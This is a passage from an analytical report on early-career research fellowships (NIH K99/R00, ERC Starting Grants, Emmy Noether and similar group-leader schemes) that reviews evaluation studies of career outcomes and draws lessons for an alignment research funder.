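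People who left the American grant system count as failures, whatever they went on to do. About 10 per cent of awardees never applied for an independent NIH grant. Schmidt and colleagues report that these people had typically moved to industry, taken an academic post abroad or failed to find a suitable position, but they don't give numbers for each or report where the unsuccessful applicants went. If many went to industry, some may now direct larger teams than the professors do. The R00 also gives fellows a financial reason to stay in American academia, so part of the gap may reflect where people lead research rather than whether they do. A funder in alignment, where a company team lead counts as a research lead, would need to record such outcomes separately.

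The comparison with F32 fellows is the weakest. Even K99 applicants whose proposals were never discussed in review were more likely than F32 fellows to apply for an independent grant. Schmidt and colleagues suggest that F32 fellows may be less committed to academic careers. K99 applicants have already signaled that they want an independent career by applying, several years into a postdoc, for an award with "independence" in its title.

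The award did not achieve NIH's main goal, to speed researchers to independence. K99 awardees took a median of eight years from the PhD to their first application for an independent grant, the same as F32 fellows and other applicants whose proposals were discussed. Applicants whose proposals were not discussed took nine years. Awardees received their first R01-type grant about ten years after the PhD, compared with ten or eleven years for the other groups.

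That result is less discouraging than it looks, because the medians leave out everyone who never applied or never won. If the award kept some slower-than-average people in research who would otherwise have given up, they would lengthen the awardees' median even if the award sped up the rest. Still, there is no evidence here that a K99 leads to earlier independence.

Most new cancer PIs have never held a K99. Schmidt and colleagues found that only 14.8 per cent of early-stage investigators who won R01-type grants from the National Cancer Institute had previously held one. The award is also hard to win. From 2007 to 2022, the institute received 2,764 K99 applications and made 512 awards.

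### How many fellows reach the second phase

In *Analysis of NIH K99/R00 awards and the career progression of awardees*, Woitowich, Hengel and colleagues studied awardees across all of NIH, not only in cancer research. They used public records, which name winners but not unsuccessful applicants, so their study describes much of what happens to fellows but can't show what would have happened to them without the award.

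They give three different figures for the share of K99 fellows who go on to the R00, which in most cases means that the fellow has found a faculty post:

- **78 per cent.** Of 3,456 K99 awards made from 2006 to 2021, 2,701 had led to an R00 by the end of 2022. This figure is too low as a measure of final success, because 426 of the remaining fellows had won their K99s in 2020 or later and might still have been looking for posts.
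- **81.8 per cent.** This is an average of yearly rates, each of which divides the number of R00s that began in one year by the number of K99s from the year before.
- **89 per cent.** This is the figure in the abstract, and it results from a mistake. The calculation included 141 people who had held their K99s in NIH's own laboratories. Those K99s do not appear in the public data, so these people were in the numerator but not in the denominator. In their published reply to reviewers, Woitowich and colleagues explain the error and correct the rate to 81.8 per cent, but the abstract and introduction still have the old number.

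The mistaken figure is still close to the share of older fellows who reached the second phase. Woitowich and colleagues found 329 fellows from 2019 or earlier who never received an R00 (another passage has 302). Taking two years of awards at the average rate off the 3,456 leaves about 2,990 K99s from that period, so about 89 or 90 per cent of them led to an R00. Similarly, about one in ten of the cancer institute's awardees never applied for an independent grant, typically because they had not activated the R00.

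A conversion rate of nine in ten is evidence that fellows can meet the condition of finding a faculty post in time. It is weak evidence that the condition or the money helps them, because NIH tells reviewers to choose people who are likely to meet it. Some of the fellows who did not convert also did well. They may have taken posts abroad, or found American posts without needing the R00.

### From the R00 to the next grant

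Woitowich and colleagues measured how long fellows took after starting the R00 to win a major NIH grant (an R01 or one of two comparable awards). The fastest group was men who moved to one of the 25 institutions with the most NIH funding. Their median time was 4.6 years, and 84.6 per cent eventually won a major grant. The slowest group was women who stayed at their K99 institution when it was outside the top 25. Their median time was 7.4 years, and only about 60 per cent won one.

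The R00 lasts three years, so even the best-placed fellows typically waited more than a year and a half after its scheduled end. The study does not count start-up money, smaller NIH grants or foundation grants, which can fill the gap. The slowest group's median is longer than the six or seven years American universities usually allow before deciding on tenure.

To separate the influences, Woitowich and colleagues used a Cox proportional hazards model, which compares the rates at which groups reach an event, here winning a major grant. Staying at the same institution had the largest effect, with a hazard ratio of 0.71. Among fellows who did not yet have a major grant, those who had stayed were winning one at a rate 29 per cent lower than comparable fellows who had moved. The hiring institution's funding had the next largest effect, followed by gender. Each disadvantage added about six months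 to the median time to a major grant and lowered the chance of ever winning one by 5 or 6 percentage points. Three disadvantages would therefore add about a year and a half, but the extreme groups differed by 2.8 years. The disadvantages may compound, or the medians for small groups may be unreliable.

Woitowich and colleagues suggest several reasons why staying might hurt. Universities may offer internal candidates smaller start-up packages and ask them to do more committee work, and grant reviewers may doubt that someone who still works near their former mentor is independent. These explanations are plausible, but selection could produce the same pattern. Fellows with several offers can choose the best one, while those who stay may have had no other offer, or may have a partner or children who cannot move. Requiring fellows to move therefore might not help them progress faster.

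NIH encourages fellows to move to a new institution but doesn't require it. About 30 per cent stayed at their postdoctoral institution in the programme's first years, and about 20 per cent have done so since 2013. In the National Cancer Institute's data, 25.1 per cent of awardees were still at their postdoctoral institution when they first applied for an R01-type grant, compared with 36.9 per cent of unsuccessful applicants whose proposals reviewers had discussed. This difference may arise because the award gives people more choice of employer, or because people with more choice are more likely to win it.

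Women received 40 per cent of the K99s and made up 40 per cent of the fellows who moved on to the R00, so they found posts as often as men did. Afterwards, though, a smaller share of the women than of the men won an R01-type grant. Woitowich and colleagues had to infer gender from first names, but the cancer institute, which used information from applicants, found a similar gap, with 61.1 per cent of its female awardees and 68.2 per cent of its male awardees winning such a grant. The award ends three years into the job, so it can do little about obstacles that come later.

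Fellows who took their R00 to a better-funded institution had more success later, but the funding of their K99 institution made no detectable difference. Well-funded institutions may help their new professors, or they may pick the ones most likely to win grants. The 25 best-funded institutions held 45 per cent of the K99s but only 32 per cent of the R00s, so many fellows trained at these institutions and then started groups elsewhere. But no one at a historically Black college or university had received a K99, and only two fellows had taken an R00 to one.

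### Changing the time limit

NIH has changed and suspended the four-year limit on postdoctoral experience more often than any other K99/R00 rule. The limit was originally five years, and NIH cut it to four for fiscal 2014 to make people independent sooner. Schmidt and colleagues mention initial studies in which the time to a first R01-type grant then fell by a year. Some of that drop would happen automatically, because excluding people in their fifth year leaves a group that finished the PhD more recently.

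A short limit also excludes people whose papers took longer to publish, whose visas arrived late or who had difficulties in their personal lives. When Schmidt and colleagues asked successful cancer PIs why they had never applied for a K99, about 31 per cent said they had been ineligible, some because of the time limit and some because they had trained as physicians on a longer timetable. The evaluation recommended a six-year limit. The National Cancer Institute adopted one when it left the common NIH scheme at the end of 2024 (NCI notice, 2025). The rest of NIH kept the four-year limit.

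NIH has also had to extend the limit temporarily three times or more:

- During the COVID-19 pandemic it gave some candidates two extra application rounds, according to FASEB's *Washington Update*, a newsletter from a federation of American biology societies.
- In June 2025 it gave others between one and three extra rounds, because of delays in submitting, reviewing and processing applications between January and May of that year (NIH (2025) calls these "system-wide disruptions").
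- In early 2026 it extended the limit again after a lapse in federal funding. NIH's *Notice of Correction to Notice of Temporary Extension of Eligibility* (2026) allows candidates whose last chance fell between September and November 2025 to apply in February or March 2026, and those whose last chance fell between January and March 2026 to apply in June or July.

These extensions help candidates who have yet to apply. They don't give current fellows more time to find a post.

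In October 2027, NIH will replace the K99/R00 with the KT1/R00, which keeps the four-year limit and also absorbs the K22, another NIH award for people moving to independence. Applicants will no longer have to submit a plan for managing and sharing their data. NIH says the notices for the existing awards will expire by 13 July 2027. These include the cancer institute's own K99 notices, so its six-year limit will end unless a new notice restores it.

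### Fewer grants at the end of the R00

A larger change outside the scheme is that it has become much harder to win the independent grant that a K99 fellow needs within a few years of starting a laboratory.

| Fiscal year | Applications for R01-type grants | New or renewed R01-type grants | Success rate | Early-stage investigators funded | Share of early-stage applicants funded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
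| 2023 | 35,072 | 7,592 | 21.6% | 1,587 | 29.8% |
| 2024 | 37,478 | 7,000 | 18.7% | 1,423 | 26.1% |
| 2025 | 42,022 | 5,471 | 13.0% | 1,144 | 18.9% |

The last column is higher than the success rate partly because it counts people, who may submit several applications in a year, rather than applications. The 18.9 per cent is NIH's figure, slightly above the AAU's. According to NIH, the number of people winning their first R01-type grant at any career stage also fell, from 2,254 in 2024 to 1,735 in 2025.

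NIH's total spending on R01-type grants rose by 4.1 per cent in 2025, to $20.8 billion. But from June 2025 it had to put half of its remaining money for new research project grants into awards paid in full at the start, instead of year by year. A five-year grant paid this way takes five years' money from a single budget, which leaves less for other applicants. In principle the pressure should ease later, because NIH owes nothing more on grants it has already paid for.

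NIH was still making fewer awards in the spring of 2026. The Association of American Medical Colleges (AAMC) counted 9,598 R01s between October 2025 and April 2026, down from 11,361 in the same months a year before and 13,597 in fiscal 2023. Research training and career development grants, the category that includes the K99, fell from 4,758 in fiscal 2023 to 2,756. These counts appear to include the yearly instalments of older grants, so paying for grants in advance would lower the counts even if NIH supported just as many scientists. But advance payment cannot be the whole explanation, because spending had also fallen. With three months of fiscal 2026 left, AAMC found that NIH had funded nearly 9,000 fewer grants than at the same point in 2024 and committed $2.6 billion less.

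The 65.6 per cent of cancer awardees who won R01-type grants did so by the end of fiscal 2022, before this squeeze. A fellow whose R00 runs out now has had the same three years to prepare but is much less likely to win one. When grants are scarce, universities may prefer candidates who bring their own money, but they may also open fewer posts, and a K99 holder without a post loses the R00.

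## Paying for a first research team: ERC Starting Grants

The ERC's Starting Grant pays for a team from the outset, whereas a K99 holder has to find a faculty post before NIH releases enough money to hire anyone. Winners receive up to €1.5 million over five years to set up a research group, or consolidate a young one, on a topic they choose. They need a European host institution that agrees to take them, but not a tenure-track post. Unlike a salary or free time, the grant lets them practise directing other people, which they need to do to become what Laudel and Gläser call masters.

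### What the grant buys

Under the rules for the 2027 round (ERC, 2026), the ERC reimburses a project's direct costs in full and adds a flat 25 per cent for overheads, so a €1.5 million grant leaves about €240,000 a year for salaries, equipment and travel. The leader must spend at least half their working time on the project. The host can be any public or private legal entity in the EU or an associated country, so a company or a non-profit institute could qualify as well as a university.

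The ERC awarded 421 grants in its 2026 round, funding 8.8 per cent of proposals at a total cost of €705 million. When it announced the results, it estimated that the grants would create more than 2,700 jobs in the winners' teams, or about six per grant. Those six people are unlikely to all be employed for the full five years. The average grant was about €1.67 million, which leaves roughly €210,000 per job after overheads. Over five years that would be €42,000 a year each, with nothing left for equipment or the leader's own salary. A typical team is probably smaller at any one time, with doctoral students and postdocs joining and leaving on shorter contracts.

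Researchers can now apply for a Starting Grant from the end of their PhD until ten years after it, counted back from 1 January 2027, according to Times Higher Education's *Scholars eligible for grants straight after PhD under ERC rules*. The previous window was two to seven years after the PhD, and in the scheme's first rounds it was two to twelve. The ERC allows extra time for parental leave, long illness, clinical training and some other interruptions, and mothers get at least 18 months per child. Nobody can hold more than one Starting Grant in a career. New PhDs will compete with people who have had almost a decade longer to build a record. Those who finished their PhD eight or nine years ago may gain most from the change.

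The ERC is widening the eligibility window for Starting Grants while making fewer of them. In 2025 it funded 478 researchers, 12.2 per cent of applicants, according to Times Higher Education's *More US researchers secure ERC grants as success rate falls* (2026). It expects to fund 373 in 2027. Even if the number of proposals stayed at the 2026 level, fewer than 8 per cent would succeed.

### How the panels choose

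Panels of scientists and scholars select the winners on excellence alone. In 2026 there were 28 panels, each covering a group of related subjects. The ERC gives each panel a budget in proportion to the sums its applicants request, so success rates hardly differ between the life sciences (9.0 per cent), the physical sciences and engineering (8.6) and the social sciences and humanities (8.8). Alignment has no panel of its own, and most of its applicants would presumably compete with other computer scientists.

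Slides from the University of Hohenheim and a leaflet from Charles University describe the two steps:

1. Panel members read the short part of the proposal, the applicant's CV and their track record. They score each application A, B or C, and at most 44 per panel go on to the next step.
2. Panel members and outside reviewers read the complete proposal, including the plan for carrying it out and the budget. The applicant then presents the project to the panel in an interview. The ERC funds the proposals that score an A, in order of rank, until the money runs out.

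If every panel interviewed the maximum of 44 applicants, the panels rejected about three-quarters of the 2026 applicants after reading only a short text and a CV, and about a third of those interviewed won a grant.

The process is also slow. Applications for the 2027 round were due on 14 October 2026. Interviews start at the end of May 2027, according to ERC's *Timeframe Starting Grant 2027 evaluation*, and winners should sign their grant agreements by late December, 14 months after the deadline. A postdoc on a one-year contract could be out of work before the money arrives.

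Applicants rejected after the interview can apply again in the next round. Those who score a B at the first step must sit out one round, and those who score a C must sit out two. In April 2026 the European Research Council announced longer bans to reduce the load on its reviewers, but it returned to the old rules the following month (Henningsen, *ERC Scientific Council readjusts rules for reapplication*, 2026). The old rules are easier on applicants who narrowly miss a grant and might otherwise give up.

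### What changes for the winners

MERCI, an ERC-funded evaluation by Huber and colleagues, provides the most detailed evidence on how the grant affects its holders. They surveyed winners and unsuccessful applicants from the 2009, 2010 and 2011 rounds about a year after the funding decision, and again about two and a half years later. More than 1,700 people gave usable answers to the first survey and about 500 to the second. They also interviewed 40 applicants from the 2009 round, 29 of them winners, and analysed the publications of applicants from 2007 and 2009. The evaluation compares winners with unsuccessful applicants in general, not only near-losers, so selection could explain part of any difference.

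Winners and losers had fairly similar records when they applied. In the life sciences, physical sciences and engineering, more than 90 per cent of each group had published at least six articles in international journals, and more than 75 per cent had at least one highly cited paper. About 44 per cent of all applicants were already professors of some rank or group leaders. Later in the grant period, the two groups differed in some respects but not in others:

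| | Winners | Unsuccessful applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Working time spent on research | 46% | 36% |
| Working time spent on teaching | 12% | 18% |
| Working time spent raising money | 8% | About 12.5% |
| Influence over their own research agenda (1 to 5, where 3 is equal to colleagues at the same career stage) | 4.22 | 4.34 |
| Influence over the allocation of staff (same scale) | 3.71 | 2.96 |
| Named leadership among the three skills they had improved most | 70% | 57% |
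| Named independent research among those three skills | 27% | 38% |
| Full or associate professor before applying | 23% | 19% |
| Full or associate professor 3.5 years after the decision | 58% | 34% |

Winners and unsuccessful applicants both felt freer to set their own research agenda than colleagues at the same career stage, and the unsuccessful applicants felt slightly freer than the winners. The winners did have more control over staff, equipment and space. Huber and colleagues conclude that the grant adds financial independence to the scientific independence that applicants already have. However, 70 per cent of winners said the grant had increased their influence over their research agenda, although the unsuccessful applicants had reached the same level without it.

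The ten-point gap in research time is harder to interpret. Huber and colleagues estimate a gain of about six points after adjusting for position, field, country, and time spent on teaching and fundraising. But reducing teaching and fundraising is one of the main ways a grant can free up time, so adjusting for them removes part of the benefit along with any differences that existed before the award. The full gain could be larger than six points, or smaller if the winners already taught less when they applied.

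Leading a team also takes time away from research. In the same model, people with very little responsibility for staff spent about 43 per cent of their time on research, compared with about 35 per cent for those with a great deal. Funders should expect good researchers to do less research themselves once a fellowship makes them group leaders.

The winners' progress was mainly in leadership, fundraising and networking. But 57 per cent of unsuccessful applicants also named leadership among their most improved skills, so many people seem to learn to lead at this career stage with or without an ERC grant. Only 2 per cent of winners named personnel management, against 29 per cent of unsuccessful applicants, even though winners rated their current ability in it more highly. Perhaps the winners thought of managing staff as part of leadership.

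More than 80 per cent of winners stayed at the institution where they had been working, and fewer than 11 per cent moved to another country. Staying was easiest for those who already had a secure post. A few winners were still postdocs and had more money than their superiors, but needed their superiors' permission to spend it. One lost a separate research grant and suspected that the funder expected the ERC money to cover the cost. Others described envy or bullying, and two changed hosts because of it, as the grant allows.

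Huber and colleagues estimate that, among applicants who were not yet associate or full professors, a typical winner had a 33 per cent chance of becoming one within about a year of the decision, compared with 8 per cent for a typical unsuccessful applicant. The new teams could hardly have produced much research by then, so the grant must have influenced universities through its name, its money or both. One interviewee had just been turned down for promotion when the ERC's letter arrived, and got the promotion after telling the university about the grant. Interviewees often valued the boost to their reputation and career more than the money. But universities also received overheads from the grants, so prestige may not be the only reason for these promotions.

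### What became of the groups

Towards the end of their grants, 82 per cent of winners had a permanent post or expected to get one at their host institution. Fewer, 62 per cent, thought their group would probably continue there in a similar form. Another 4 per cent expected to move it elsewhere, 16 per cent expected it to dissolve, and 17 per cent did not know.

In the life sciences, 83 per cent of winners expected their group to continue at the same institution, compared with 41 per cent in the social sciences and 27 per cent in the humanities. The last two figures come from 17 and 11 people, so they are very rough. But the pattern is plausible, because laboratory science depends on standing teams, while historians and philosophers often work alone.

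When Huber and colleagues asked what it would take to keep the group going, 93 per cent of respondents named further outside funding, and only 41 per cent named money from the host. Starting Grant holders therefore face much the same problem as R00 holders, who also need a large new grant soon after the first one ends. The ERC's next step is the Consolidator Grant, worth up to €2 million, for people 5 to 15 years past the PhD. Starting Grant holders can apply once their grant is within two years of ending.

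A group that dissolves has not necessarily failed. Some leaders preferred a smaller team, and others said their staff were leaving to develop their own careers. If a postdoc leaves to start a group, the field gains a leader even though the original team shrinks. Other leaders expected their groups to break up for worse reasons, including a lack of support from the host and, in countries such as Germany and France, legal limits on re-employing postdocs. Huber and colleagues recorded these expectations before the grants ended and did not check which groups survived.

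### Nine years of publications

Ghirelli and colleagues followed ERC applicants for much longer, using a publication database to track each person's output for up to nine years after the application, four years beyond the end of a typical grant. Their sample was 6,777 people who had reached the second step of an ERC competition between 2007 and 2013. Of these, 3,521 had applied for Starting Grants and the rest for Advanced Grants, which go to established researchers.

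They first used regression discontinuity to compare applicants within a few places of the funding line. Starting Grant applicants just above the line did not publish significantly more papers than those just below it, nor did they publish more in leading journals or attract more citations. Physics was the only exception, with gains in the number of papers and in the h-index. With eleven fields and five measures of output, two or three such results would appear by chance, so the physics finding is weak evidence of a real effect.

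Near-winners' later papers acknowledged more EU grants than near-losers' papers did, which Ghirelli and colleagues interpret as a Matthew effect. Some of this gap is automatic, because the ERC grant is an EU grant and co-authors' grants are also counted. The total number of grants from all sources was about the same for both groups, so near-losers must have made up the difference with non-EU grants. However, this count gives a small travel grant the same weight as a €1.5 million grant.

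This helps to explain why output didn't differ, and MERCI provides some support for the explanation. Applicants in the life sciences, physical sciences and engineering told Huber and colleagues that they could have done their projects without the ERC, perhaps on a smaller budget. Those in the social sciences and humanities more often said the grant was essential.

### Comparing changes instead of levels

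Ghirelli and colleagues also wanted to know what the grant did for people far above the funding line, whom regression discontinuity cannot assess. For this they used difference-in-differences, which compares how much winners and losers changed over time:

effect = (winners after − winners before) − (losers after − losers before)

Suppose, using invented numbers, that winners had each published 20 papers by the year before the decision and 60 by nine years after it, while losers went from 18 to 50. Winners gained 40 papers and losers 32, so the method would attribute eight papers per winner to the grant. The method subtracts the winners' initial lead of two papers.

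The calculation depends on parallel trends, the assumption that without the grant, winners would have gained as much as losers did. Ghirelli and colleagues checked whether the two groups had followed similar trends in the five years before the application, and adjusted for differences in their earlier publications. To make the groups more alike, they used only the better-ranked half of the losers.

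This method did find gains. Nine years on, Starting Grant winners had published more articles in the top 1 per cent of journals and had a higher h-index than the trend among unsuccessful applicants would suggest. Across the two types of grant, output rose in chemistry, medicine, the study of the universe and Earth, and two groups of social sciences. For Starting Grants, the gains were largest in chemistry. Gains usually took seven years or more to appear, so an evaluation that stopped at the end of the grant would have missed most of them.

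The two methods disagree mostly because they cover different groups of people. When Ghirelli and colleagues compared only the lower-ranked half of the winners with the best-ranked rejected applicants, the difference-in-differences estimate also showed no gain in output. All the evidence of a gain came from the higher-ranked half.

Only the top-ranked winners show gains, perhaps because the strongest applicants have better ideas and make better use of a team. Another possible explanation is that the panels recognised people whose output would have pulled away from the losers' even without a grant. The check on earlier trends cannot rule this out, because panels also interview applicants and judge their plans, which may reveal promise that past papers do not. Ghirelli and colleagues regard the flat earlier trends as grounds for calling the effect causal, but parallel trends are hardest to believe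 for the top-ranked winners, who differ most from the losers.

Regression discontinuity relies on a weaker assumption, that near-winners and near-losers were alike before the decision. Ghirelli and colleagues checked nine characteristics of Starting Grant applicants and found a significant difference between the two groups in only one. Near-winners had published their first paper about 1.8 years earlier than near-losers, so they might have been slightly more experienced.

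Ghirelli and colleagues excluded 720 unsuccessful applications, almost a fifth of the total, because the applicants later won an ERC grant, which the researchers reasoned would also affect their outcomes. But these applicants were probably among the strongest of those rejected, so excluding them makes the winners look better by comparison. This makes the lack of a gain near the funding line more convincing and the gains at the top less convincing.

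ERC grants have also become harder to win since then. In the rounds that Ghirelli and colleagues studied, about 30 per cent of applicants reached the second step and about half of those won, for an overall success rate of around 15 per cent. That figure averages several types of grant; the rate for Starting Grants in 2026 was 8.8 per cent. Some of today's near-losers might have won comfortably in the early rounds. If the gains for top-ranked applicants are real, the ERC may now be turning away people who would benefit.

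### What publication counts leave out

The ERC's own review of its projects, *The ERC pioneering years*, relies on expert judgement instead of publication counts. Between 2015 and 2022, panels of three or four independent scientists assessed a random sample of about 40 per cent of the completed projects from the ERC's 2007–2013 programme. They judged that 20 per cent had produced a breakthrough and another 58 per cent a major advance. The number of breakthroughs grew in step with the ERC's budget, which the ERC interprets as a sign that it could fund more projects without losing quality.

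The review did not assess what unsuccessful applicants achieved, so it cannot show what the grants caused. Its results are compatible with those of Ghirelli and colleagues, because researchers near the funding line may do equally excellent work whether the ERC or another funder supports them.

A grant could also change the kind of research people do without changing how much they publish. The ERC wants to support ground-breaking, high-risk projects, but Ghirelli and colleagues had no good measure of whether it does. Ciarli, Visentin and Yildiz, in *How Groundbreaking is ERC-Funded Science?*, report that funded researchers' work was no more novel than that of equally excellent unfunded applicants. The research abstract in Marginal Revolution's *A new study of the European Research Council* (2022) reports that risk-taking did not increase significantly after an award and that the ERC was less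 likely to select people with a history of risky work. Both studies judge risk by the novelty of publications, so they may miss bold research programmes that produce safe-looking papers.

The largest omission is that neither Huber and colleagues nor Ghirelli and colleagues followed the people whom grant holders hired. A paper by a doctoral student and a supervisor adds to the supervisor's publication count, but that count doesn't measure whether the student learned to run a project. One Starting Grant holder, the microbiologist Thijs Ettema, told the ERC that the grant had allowed him to train many students and postdocs. If one member of a six-person team later led a group because of that experience, the grant would have produced an extra leader even if its holder would have succeeded without it.

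Near-winners did not publish more than near-losers, but a funder that wants leaders cannot judge the grants on publication records alone. Near-losers may have built teams of similar size with other grants, in which case the ERC added little. Or winners may have built larger teams and spent more time supervising, which would have benefited their team members' careers.

An alignment funder could learn more by recording how many people each fellow directs, whether the group outlives the first grant, and what its members do next. A scheme that made ten awards a year on the ERC's scale would pay for about 60 team members, so the funder could study more careers than if it followed only the fellows. To estimate the fellowship's effect, the funder would need the same records for applicants who narrowly missed an award and for the people they went on to hire.

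## Giving a young scientist a group for a fixed term

An ERC grant pays for a team, but its holder may have no lasting job. Some funders and institutes instead give a young scientist a job leading a small group, with a salary, a budget and the freedom to work without a professor's approval. The position usually lasts five to nine years, after which the leader has to leave or pass a review.

In Germany, giving a young scientist a group was a deliberate break with custom. Böhmer and von Ins (2009), in *Different — not just by label*, explain that postdocs traditionally worked on projects that professors usually chose. Universities expected future professors to complete a habilitation, a second large piece of research after the PhD. According to Heidler (2016), in *Career Paths in the Emmy Noether Programme and the Heisenberg Fellowship*, the DFG introduced the Emmy Noether groups in 1999 partly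 to open a route to a professorship without a habilitation.

### How long the post lasts and what ends it

Similar schemes exist in several countries, with different terms:

| Scheme | Length | Group and money | Review | At the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emmy Noether group | 6 years | Leader's salary, staff and project costs, with no upper limit | After 3 years | The leader needs a new post |
| Max Planck Research Group | 5 or 6 years at first, up to about 9 | Salary and a small staff | Before any extension | The leader leaves |
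| EMBL group | Up to 9 years | Small team on the institute's core budget | During the first 5 years | The leader leaves |
| Francis Crick Institute, early-career group | 6 years, then 6 more | Small team on the institute's core budget | Before the second 6 years | The leader leaves |
| Royal Society University Research Fellowship | 8 years | Up to £1.8 million | Midway; decides years 6 to 8 | The host or another university may hire the fellow |
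| NIH Early Independence Award | Up to 5 years | $250,000 a year plus overheads | Routine progress reports | The leader needs other grants, and often a new post |
| Whitehead and Sandler fellows | About 5 years | Small team paid for by the host | By the host | The fellow looks for a faculty post |

The DFG accepts applications for Emmy Noether groups all year, and researchers in medicine may apply up to six years after the doctorate instead of the usual four. The DFG (2024) also requires substantial international research experience and excludes anyone with a permanent post. Under DFG guidelines, leaders submit a report six months before their three-year review. A leader who spends the first six months hiring has two years of work to show, and the group's first doctoral students will probably not have finished their degrees.

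The Max Planck Society, which runs a large network of research institutes in Germany, appoints group leaders on similar terms. They work inside one of its institutes but independently of the institute's directors.

The European Molecular Biology Laboratory (EMBL), an intergovernmental institute headquartered in Heidelberg, and the Francis Crick Institute, a biomedical institute in London, replace many of their group leaders by design. An EMBL leader who passes the review normally stays nine years and then leaves, however good their work. Future employers therefore have no reason to see the departure as a failure, as they might if a university had denied someone tenure.

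The Royal Society, Britain's national academy of science, funds fellows at universities and research institutes. *Royal Society Early-career Research Fellowships* (2025), a report by the British careers research organisation CRAC, sets out the rules for the Society's University Research Fellowships. Applicants need three to eight years of postdoctoral experience and cannot already hold a permanent post. The Royal Society made 54 of these awards in 2022/23. Fellows build up a group over the eight years of the fellowship and do not have to leave the host institution afterwards.

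A few American schemes, including the NIH Early Independence Award, let scientists skip the postdoc. The award's $250,000 a year excludes overheads, whereas the R00's similar maximum includes them. NIH's *Frequently Asked Questions* states that awardees must spend at least 80 per cent of their time on research. Candidates must not yet be independent when they apply, but a host must have promised them an independent position. Each institution may submit only two applications, so some universities run their own competition first.

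The Whitehead Institute, a biomedical institute in Cambridge, Massachusetts, hires people at a similar stage, as does the Sandler Fellows programme at the University of California, San Francisco. Both provide space and a small team for several years, after which fellows compete for ordinary faculty posts. Each programme takes only a few people at a time, too few to learn much about its effect from a statistical comparison.

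### What became of Emmy Noether leaders

*Postdocs in Deutschland* (Böhmer, Hornbostel and Meuser, 2008) compared Emmy Noether leaders with rejected applicants. The researchers surveyed applicants online, interviewed some of the leaders, and analysed publications in medicine, physics, biology and chemistry. Of the former leaders who responded, 48 per cent had a permanent professorship, compared with 10 per cent of the rejected applicants.

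The two groups' publications and citations did not clearly differ before or after the funding decision. People with similar records therefore had very different careers, as one would expect if the award helped mainly by certifying its recipients' quality. Leading a group may also have helped more directly, because an appointment committee could see that the candidate had already done part of a professor's job.

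Selection remains a possible cause, however, because the reviewers looked beyond past papers and gave great weight to the project, its feasibility and the proposed host. Applicants who planned well and chose a strong host may have had better prospects anyway. The rejected group may also have included recent applicants who had had little time to find a professorship.

Böhmer and colleagues doubt that reviewers can pick the best future researchers from many good ones. The entry requirements already discourage weaker candidates from applying, so the rejected applicants were a strong group, and most of them stayed in science. In interviews, the successful applicants said they had planned an academic career early and sought out opportunities. Böhmer and colleagues think many of the rejected applicants had the same drive, since they persisted with their project ideas without the award.

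Funded and rejected applicants also rated their own abilities similarly, including their soft skills. This is surprising, because several years of running a group should teach people something about managing others. Perhaps the rejected applicants learned as much in other jobs, as MERCI's results for unsuccessful ERC applicants suggest, or perhaps people are poor judges of their own management.

Heidler's study for the DFG allows a fairer comparison, because it covers only people whose applications the DFG decided in 2007 and 2008. He used CVs and other records instead of a survey, so unsuccessful people could not drop out by failing to reply. The funded and rejected applicants were about the same age, and both groups had finished their doctorates at about 30. By the summer of 2015 their positions were as follows:

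| Position in 2015 | Funded (139 people) | Rejected (194 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Professor or equivalent | 62.6% | 28.9% |
| Established researcher who leads projects | 33.8% | 45.4% |
| Researcher with less independence, or outside academic research | 3.6% | 25.8% |

Funded applicants were ahead by 34 percentage points in professorships or equivalent posts, but by 22 points when the count also includes established researchers who lead projects. The broader measure is closer to what an alignment funder wants, although it still leaves out people who lead research in a company without publishing.

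Emmy Noether leaders reached professor level more than twice as often as rejected applicants. Heidler did not adjust for applicants' earlier records and included people whom the reviewers ranked far apart, so this comparison doesn't show how much the award itself contributed. Among applicants close to the funding line for the Dutch Veni, winners became full professors about one and a half times as often as those who were rejected.

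Among funded applicants, 61 per cent of women and 63 per cent of men had reached professor level. Among rejected applicants, 19 per cent of women and 32 per cent of men had. Heidler suggests that women find it harder to recover from a setback. This is plausible, but the rejected group included only 47 women, so chance could explain much of the difference. If the pattern is real, helping applicants who narrowly miss out might benefit women more than men.

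Many leaders became professors without a habilitation. Heidler reports that about 30 per cent of the funded applicants had one, compared with 47 per cent in the earlier study. One reason to complete a habilitation was that it made the right to award doctorates easier to get at some universities. Leaders without this right could hire and teach doctoral students but needed a professor's help to award them a degree. Böhmer discusses new difficulties and conflicts caused by young leaders having so much independence from professors.

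### What became of Royal Society fellows

CRAC's survey for the Royal Society had no comparison group, but it measured leadership more directly than most evaluations of fellowships. Ninety-eight University Research Fellows who had finished since 2017 responded. By the year their award ended, 97 per cent had recruited at least one researcher and 98 per cent had supervised a doctoral student to completion. Among those working in universities, 94 per cent already had a permanent position.

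These fellows had become what Laudel and Gläser call masters. At the time of the survey, about nine in ten of those still doing research had at least one doctoral student in their group, and three-quarters had at least one postdoc. These counts would also suit an alignment scheme, because they apply equally to companies, non-profits and universities.

The survey cannot show how many fellows would have led groups without the award. Recent fellows had spent an average of 5.9 years in research between the PhD and the fellowship, up from 3.1 years for those who finished before 1998. After an eight-year award, they were about 14 years past the PhD. Many scientists who stay in research that long have a permanent post, so the 94 per cent figure is less impressive than it would be for people in their early thirties.

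The survey probably also misses some fellows who left academia, because CRAC found them harder to trace. Its promotion figures are inconsistent too. According to the report, 45 per cent of recent fellows took a professor-level post as their first job after the award, but 74 per cent had obtained one by the year the award ended. Respondents may have understood the questions differently.

Ninety-five per cent of recent fellows agreed that the award had made it easier to get a permanent job. In the Royal Society's *Career pathway tracker* (2025), the mathematician David Loeffler attributes his permanent post mainly to the fellowship's prestige and money. The university committed itself to the post in advance, which is called a "proleptic" appointment. Under this arrangement, the host pays little for the researcher's first years and has a long time to plan for the salary.

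### Starting straight after the PhD

NIH commissioned an independent evaluation of the Early Independence Award from the Science and Technology Policy Institute, an American research centre that advises the federal government. *Evaluation of the NIH Early Independence Award Initiative* (Tinkle, Han and colleagues, 2020) covers all 39 scientists who won the award in fiscal years 2011 to 2013. It did not follow rejected applicants, who would have been a natural comparison group. NIH reports a success rate of 20 per cent for fiscal 2021 to 2025, so at ten awards a year, a later evaluation could follow about 40 rejected applicants annually.

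Tinkle and colleagues first looked for young scientists who had won similar awards from private foundations. They found 17, but 14 of them had also won the Early Independence Award, which left too few for a comparison. They took this overlap as further evidence that NIH had identified exceptional people. The overlap could also be a Matthew effect, in which winning one award helped people win the other.

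The comparison group was 117 scientists who had won a first R01 in the same years, matched with the awardees by the size and length of the grant. The R01 winners who later answered a survey averaged almost eight years of research experience between their final degree or clinical training and the grant, compared with less than one year for the awardees.

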